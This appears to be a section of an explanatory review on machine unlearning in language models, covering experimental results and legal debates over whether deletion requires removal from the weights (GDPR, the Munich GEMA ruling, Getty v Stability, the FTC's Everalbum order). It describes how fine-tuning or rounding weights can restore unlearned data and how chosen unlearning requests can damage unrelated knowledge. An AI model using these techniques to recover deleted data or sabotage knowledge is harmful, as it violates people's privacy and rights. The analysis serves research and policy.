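| Facts unlearned | Qwen: path score | Qwen: local knowledge | Gemma: path score | Gemma: local knowledge |
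|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.794 | 88.9% | 0.568 | 89.7% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.965 | 64.7% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.700 | 90.0% |

Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma gave a perfect path score, but only because it ruined the model, which also scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left many paths usable. In Qwen, unlearning only the targets had already broken most of the paths, presumably because it damaged neighbouring facts too. The minimum cut therefore added less than one might expect.

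A model may still be able to infer the target through a path that the search misses. For Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid paths, about half as many as the 2,794 in a separate graph built from the books. The method also worked less well on longer lists, with the average path score falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

These scores come from multiple-choice questions, so the method may only have suppressed the supporting facts.

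### Losing facts that nobody asked to remove

The facts in the Weasley example are clearly connected. A model can also link subjects with no obvious connection, because it uses the same directions in its internal activity to represent several things.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that requests to remove one set of people, brands or concepts could damage a model's knowledge of others that nobody had named. The damage followed overlaps in the model's internal activity, so the two sets didn't have to resemble each other. Permitted requests could therefore damage knowledge that the developer would never agree to remove, either by accident or because someone chose them for that purpose.

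The researchers scored the models' answers from 0 for wrong to 1 for right. Across general facts, medical terms and knowledge about social groups, requests chosen for their overlap lowered scores on the unnamed subjects by an average of 0.331, while scores on unrelated knowledge fell by only 0.082. The same number of random requests lowered scores on the unnamed subjects by 0.052, so overlap mattered much more than the number of requests. A developer who checked only whether the requested subjects were gone would have missed the damage.

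Li and colleagues also developed a repair, which trains the model on the damaged subjects while trying to keep the unlearning targets suppressed. In a Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent, the repair raised the score for the damaged general facts from 0.498 to 0.800, compared with 0.842 before unlearning. But the score for the targets also rose, from 0.377 to 0.590, about halfway back to its original 0.830.

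## What courts and regulators count as deletion

When the law requires a developer to delete something, a court or regulator may have to decide whether hiding it is enough. Data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Copyright law can forbid an unlicensed copy even if nobody looks at it. Both predate today's language models, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to a model's weights.

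### The right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 17, a person can require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay on any of six grounds. These include cases where the organisation no longer needs the data, relied on consent that the person has withdrawn, or used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims and some research.

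The GDPR doesn't define erasure. Machine learning researchers often assume that the right to erasure also covers models trained on a person's data, but Bogen and colleagues note that this is still disputed. They think it would be extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model also learned from data about thousands of other people.

The legal standard for personal data is less demanding than the strict definition of removal. Data is personal if it relates to an identifiable person, and the GDPR counts only the means of identification that people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Information that someone could recover from a model only through months of expensive work might therefore fall outside the law.

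### Do weights contain personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which in the authority's view no longer relate to any individual. The authority added that an output matching a real person's details could be a coincidence, and that extracting training data might take a disproportionate effort. By this reasoning, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but can't require changes to the model inside it, so suppressing the output would be enough.

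The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that ordinary or deliberate queries would produce it. The test covers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board also expects developers to document how well their models resist such attacks.

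Under the Board's test, the result depends on who can obtain the model. Most people can only send prompts to a model if the company keeps its weights private, but anyone can round or fine-tune published weights. A single step of fine-tuning undid much of the unlearning for most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested, and a regulator would have little reason to consider such an easy step unlikely. The same unlearned model could therefore count as anonymous while its weights are private but not once they are published.

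Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak, because a PDF can also store its text as compressed numbers, and the names are still in it. The argument about coincidence is better, because a model that gives someone's correct birth year may have guessed it. A correct answer about one person is therefore much weaker evidence of storage than a long passage reproduced word for word.

### Is an output filter enough?

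Germany's data protection authorities said in joint guidance in May 2024 that filtering a model's outputs does not generally count as erasure under Article 17, because the data behind an output may still be available in the model in a form that can be linked to a person. They still considered filters useful for protecting people.

France's authority, the CNIL, was more flexible in its 2025 guidance. It preferred retraining where the model itself contains personal data, but allowed effective filters where retraining would be disproportionate. It also advised developers to block personal details in general instead of keeping a list of everyone who has asked for deletion, since that list would itself hold personal data.

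Two complaints from noyb, an Austrian privacy group, show why regulators have to decide whether a company can block false information or must correct or remove it in the model. In 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as a convicted murderer. By then, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model, and that a company can't comply with the law by hiding it from users while continuing to process it.

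In the Norwegian case, a filter could protect the man better than removing data would. The story about him was false, so it may never have appeared in the training data. The model could have produced it by combining his real name with patterns from crime reports. A new model trained without any text about him might still invent something similar, whereas a filter might block it.

Most developers already rely on filters. In July 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, brought together technical experts and data protection regulators. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the experts agreed developers weren't routinely retraining models or editing their weights to make them unlearn. A developer could save up deletion requests until it next retrained a model, but the experts pointed out that companies may update an old base model instead of training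 a new one. Finding the data is also hard, since people write the same address in many different ways.

### Song lyrics in the weights of GPT-4

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The lyrics had been in the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", and it returned the lyrics with some changes. The lawyers used custom chatbots with web search switched off, so the words had to come from the model.

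On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It treated the match between the lyrics and the outputs as proof that the models had memorised the lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance.

The court then held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model. According to the headnotes in the official text of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a work is copied if it has been fixed in physical form and someone can make it perceptible, even indirectly. It was enough that the model contained the parameters into which training had broken up the lyrics, and GEMA didn't have to point to a separate block of data containing each song. The court also considered it irrelevant that the model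 held the lyrics only as probabilities, because EU law covers copies in any form.

German law has an exception for text and data mining that lets people copy works to analyse them. The court applied it to preparing the training data but not to training the model, because the lyrics remained in the model afterwards.

The court's order separately bans copying the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. An output filter might satisfy the second ban, but it would leave the copies that the first forbids. Each violation can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. OpenAI had warned that a ban on copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany, and had asked for at least six months to make changes.

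However, the court inferred what was in the weights from the outputs. If OpenAI had suppressed the lyrics well enough to defeat simple prompts, GEMA could have found it much harder to prove its case, even if the weights still contained every word. The court also didn't have to decide whether a lyric that reappears only after someone rounds or fine-tunes the weights is still a copy. Its phrase about making a work perceptible "indirectly" could cover this, although fine-tuning might itself have taught the model the words.

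Legal scholars have disagreed about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites one who found its core convincing and another, Peukert, who objected that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work. Peukert is right about single weights, because many texts have shaped each one. But if a model without web access produces several verses of a song from its title alone, the information must be somewhere in the weights, since the title doesn't contain the lyrics.

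OpenAI's case is pending before Munich's higher regional court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In July 2026, the same chamber of the lower court ruled similarly against Suno, whose model generates music. It ordered the company to stop storing six works in its model "as parameters or other data structures", in the words of PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. That judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent published *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. Because the same chamber decided both cases, the second ruling adds little independent support for the first.

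### Why a London court reached the opposite result

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. For instance, importing pirated books can be secondary infringement even if they were printed abroad.

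Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" under the relevant law. But she held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy, and that the weights had never contained or stored Getty's works (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

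This ruling does not directly contradict the Munich judgment, because the two courts had different questions to answer. Getty did not argue that the model contained copies of its photographs, according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*. It argued only that the statute didn't require the model to contain any. GEMA had shown the Munich court that the model in its case output the lyrics to nine songs.

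| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Main claim about the model | It contains copies of the lyrics | Making it in the UK would have infringed copyright |
| Evidence that the model contained the works | Lyrics produced from simple prompts | Getty did not argue that it did |
| Ruling on the model | Memorised lyrics are copies | The model is not an infringing copy |
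| Appeal | Pending in Munich | Permission granted in December 2025 |

Both courts could therefore be right about the facts before them. The London and Munich judgments are both consistent with weights containing copies of some training data but not all of it.

When the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal, the judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The appeal has since reached the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, regardless of what it contains. Unlearning would then be no defence, since even perfect removal doesn't change how the model was made. But Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the web version of Stable Diffusion runs on servers outside the UK, so only the downloadable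 weights would count as imported.

The EU's highest court may settle part of the question for member states. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court has asked it whether training a language model and producing its outputs count as copying (Stephenson Harwood, *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*). An adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable if its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). A final ruling that covered only the answers would leave the legal status of the model's weights unsettled.

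### Destroying the whole model

A regulator can avoid these questions by ordering a company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop its face recognition technology.

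The order required Everalbum to delete the photos and face data in question, as well as any models or algorithms it had developed, even partly, from users' biometric information. A model had to be deleted because the company had used the data to build it, and the FTC didn't have to show that anyone could recover a face from the weights. The order also stopped Everalbum from profiting from data it should not have used, which unlearning a few faces would not have done.

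Destroying a model is the strictest form of deletion, but it also destroys everything the model learned from data nobody objects to. This may be reasonable for a face recognition model built on improperly obtained photos, but it would be a much harsher response to one passage in a large language model's training data. The European Data Protection Board says authorities can order a developer to erase a model, but only if this is proportionate.

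In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose targeted unlearning for less serious violations and destruction of the model for the worst. This would give regulators an option between destroying a model and leaving it unchanged, but they would have to decide how well unlearning must work to be accepted as a remedy.

### Where unlearning and the law fail to match

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what people want from them:

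| Mismatch | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data | If a law requires removal from the training data, a filter will probably not satisfy it |
| Removing training data does not reliably suppress outputs | A model may generate a deleted phone number from what it knows about other numbers |
| A model is not the same as its outputs | A model retrained without someone's records may still infer their health from similar people's records and details in a prompt |
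| Outputs are not the same as their uses | People can use a harmless-looking answer to do harm |
| Unlearning can have unintended effects | Removing one set of facts may change answers about others |

The second mismatch makes it hard to decide what to delete. A developer who wants to remove Spiderman could delete the copyrighted pictures it finds, but pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween would remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but would damage the model far too much.

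US copyright law adds another difficulty because whether an output infringes can depend on whether it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, which courts decide case by case. Bogen and colleagues argue that no program can apply this test reliably, so a developer can't simply set an unlearning algorithm to suppress every infringing image. They don't address whether the weights are copies, which was the central issue in the Munich case.

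They advise judges and policymakers to expect reasonable best efforts from developers, not perfect results. They also suggest considering how the information came out, since exposing it may have taken unusual and deliberate attacks. The Munich court made a similar distinction for outputs. It held OpenAI responsible for answers to simple prompts, but accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer. It did not give developers the same allowance for copies in the weights.

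The experts at the 2025 roundtable added that tests should match the legal aim. A developer should check for word-for-word copying if the aim is to stop a model from reciting a book, but check whether the model reveals the facts in any wording if the aim is to protect someone's privacy. A filter that blocks exact copying could easily let the same facts through in a paraphrase.

### The case for demanding proof of removal

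At least one expert at the roundtable thought that what a model stores matters regardless of what it usually outputs, because people can get around filters. A filter also protects only the service it is attached to, so it doesn't help if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

Hutson and colleagues argue that unlearning can satisfy privacy law in form while failing its purpose. Privacy law is meant to give people control over their information, and they don't have it if the information still shapes a model's answers. They also cite research showing that unlearning can create a new leak, because someone who can compare a model before and after unlearning may be able to work out whose data the developer deleted. Comparing two releases of a document can likewise reveal a name that is blacked out in only one.

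Another argument for requiring the developer to provide evidence of deletion is that it would reduce an unfair advantage. The developer has the weights and the training records, while the person asking for deletion can usually only query a chatbot. If the law requires that person to show that the information remains, a developer benefits from hiding it well.

No known test of a large model, including fine-tuning it on other facts, can prove that information has been deleted. A literal demand for proof would leave developers little choice but to retrain from scratch for every request, which they can't afford.

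Hutson and colleagues suggest using filters for everyday safety and methods with stronger guarantees for legally significant requests. The stronger methods would also leave a record for auditors. The standard should depend on how people can access the model, too. For a private model, a regulator could reasonably accept a filter along with documented attempts to get past it, and require more if those attempts succeed. Developers can't recall downloaded copies of a model with public weights, so they should have to test before release whether fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights restores the information.
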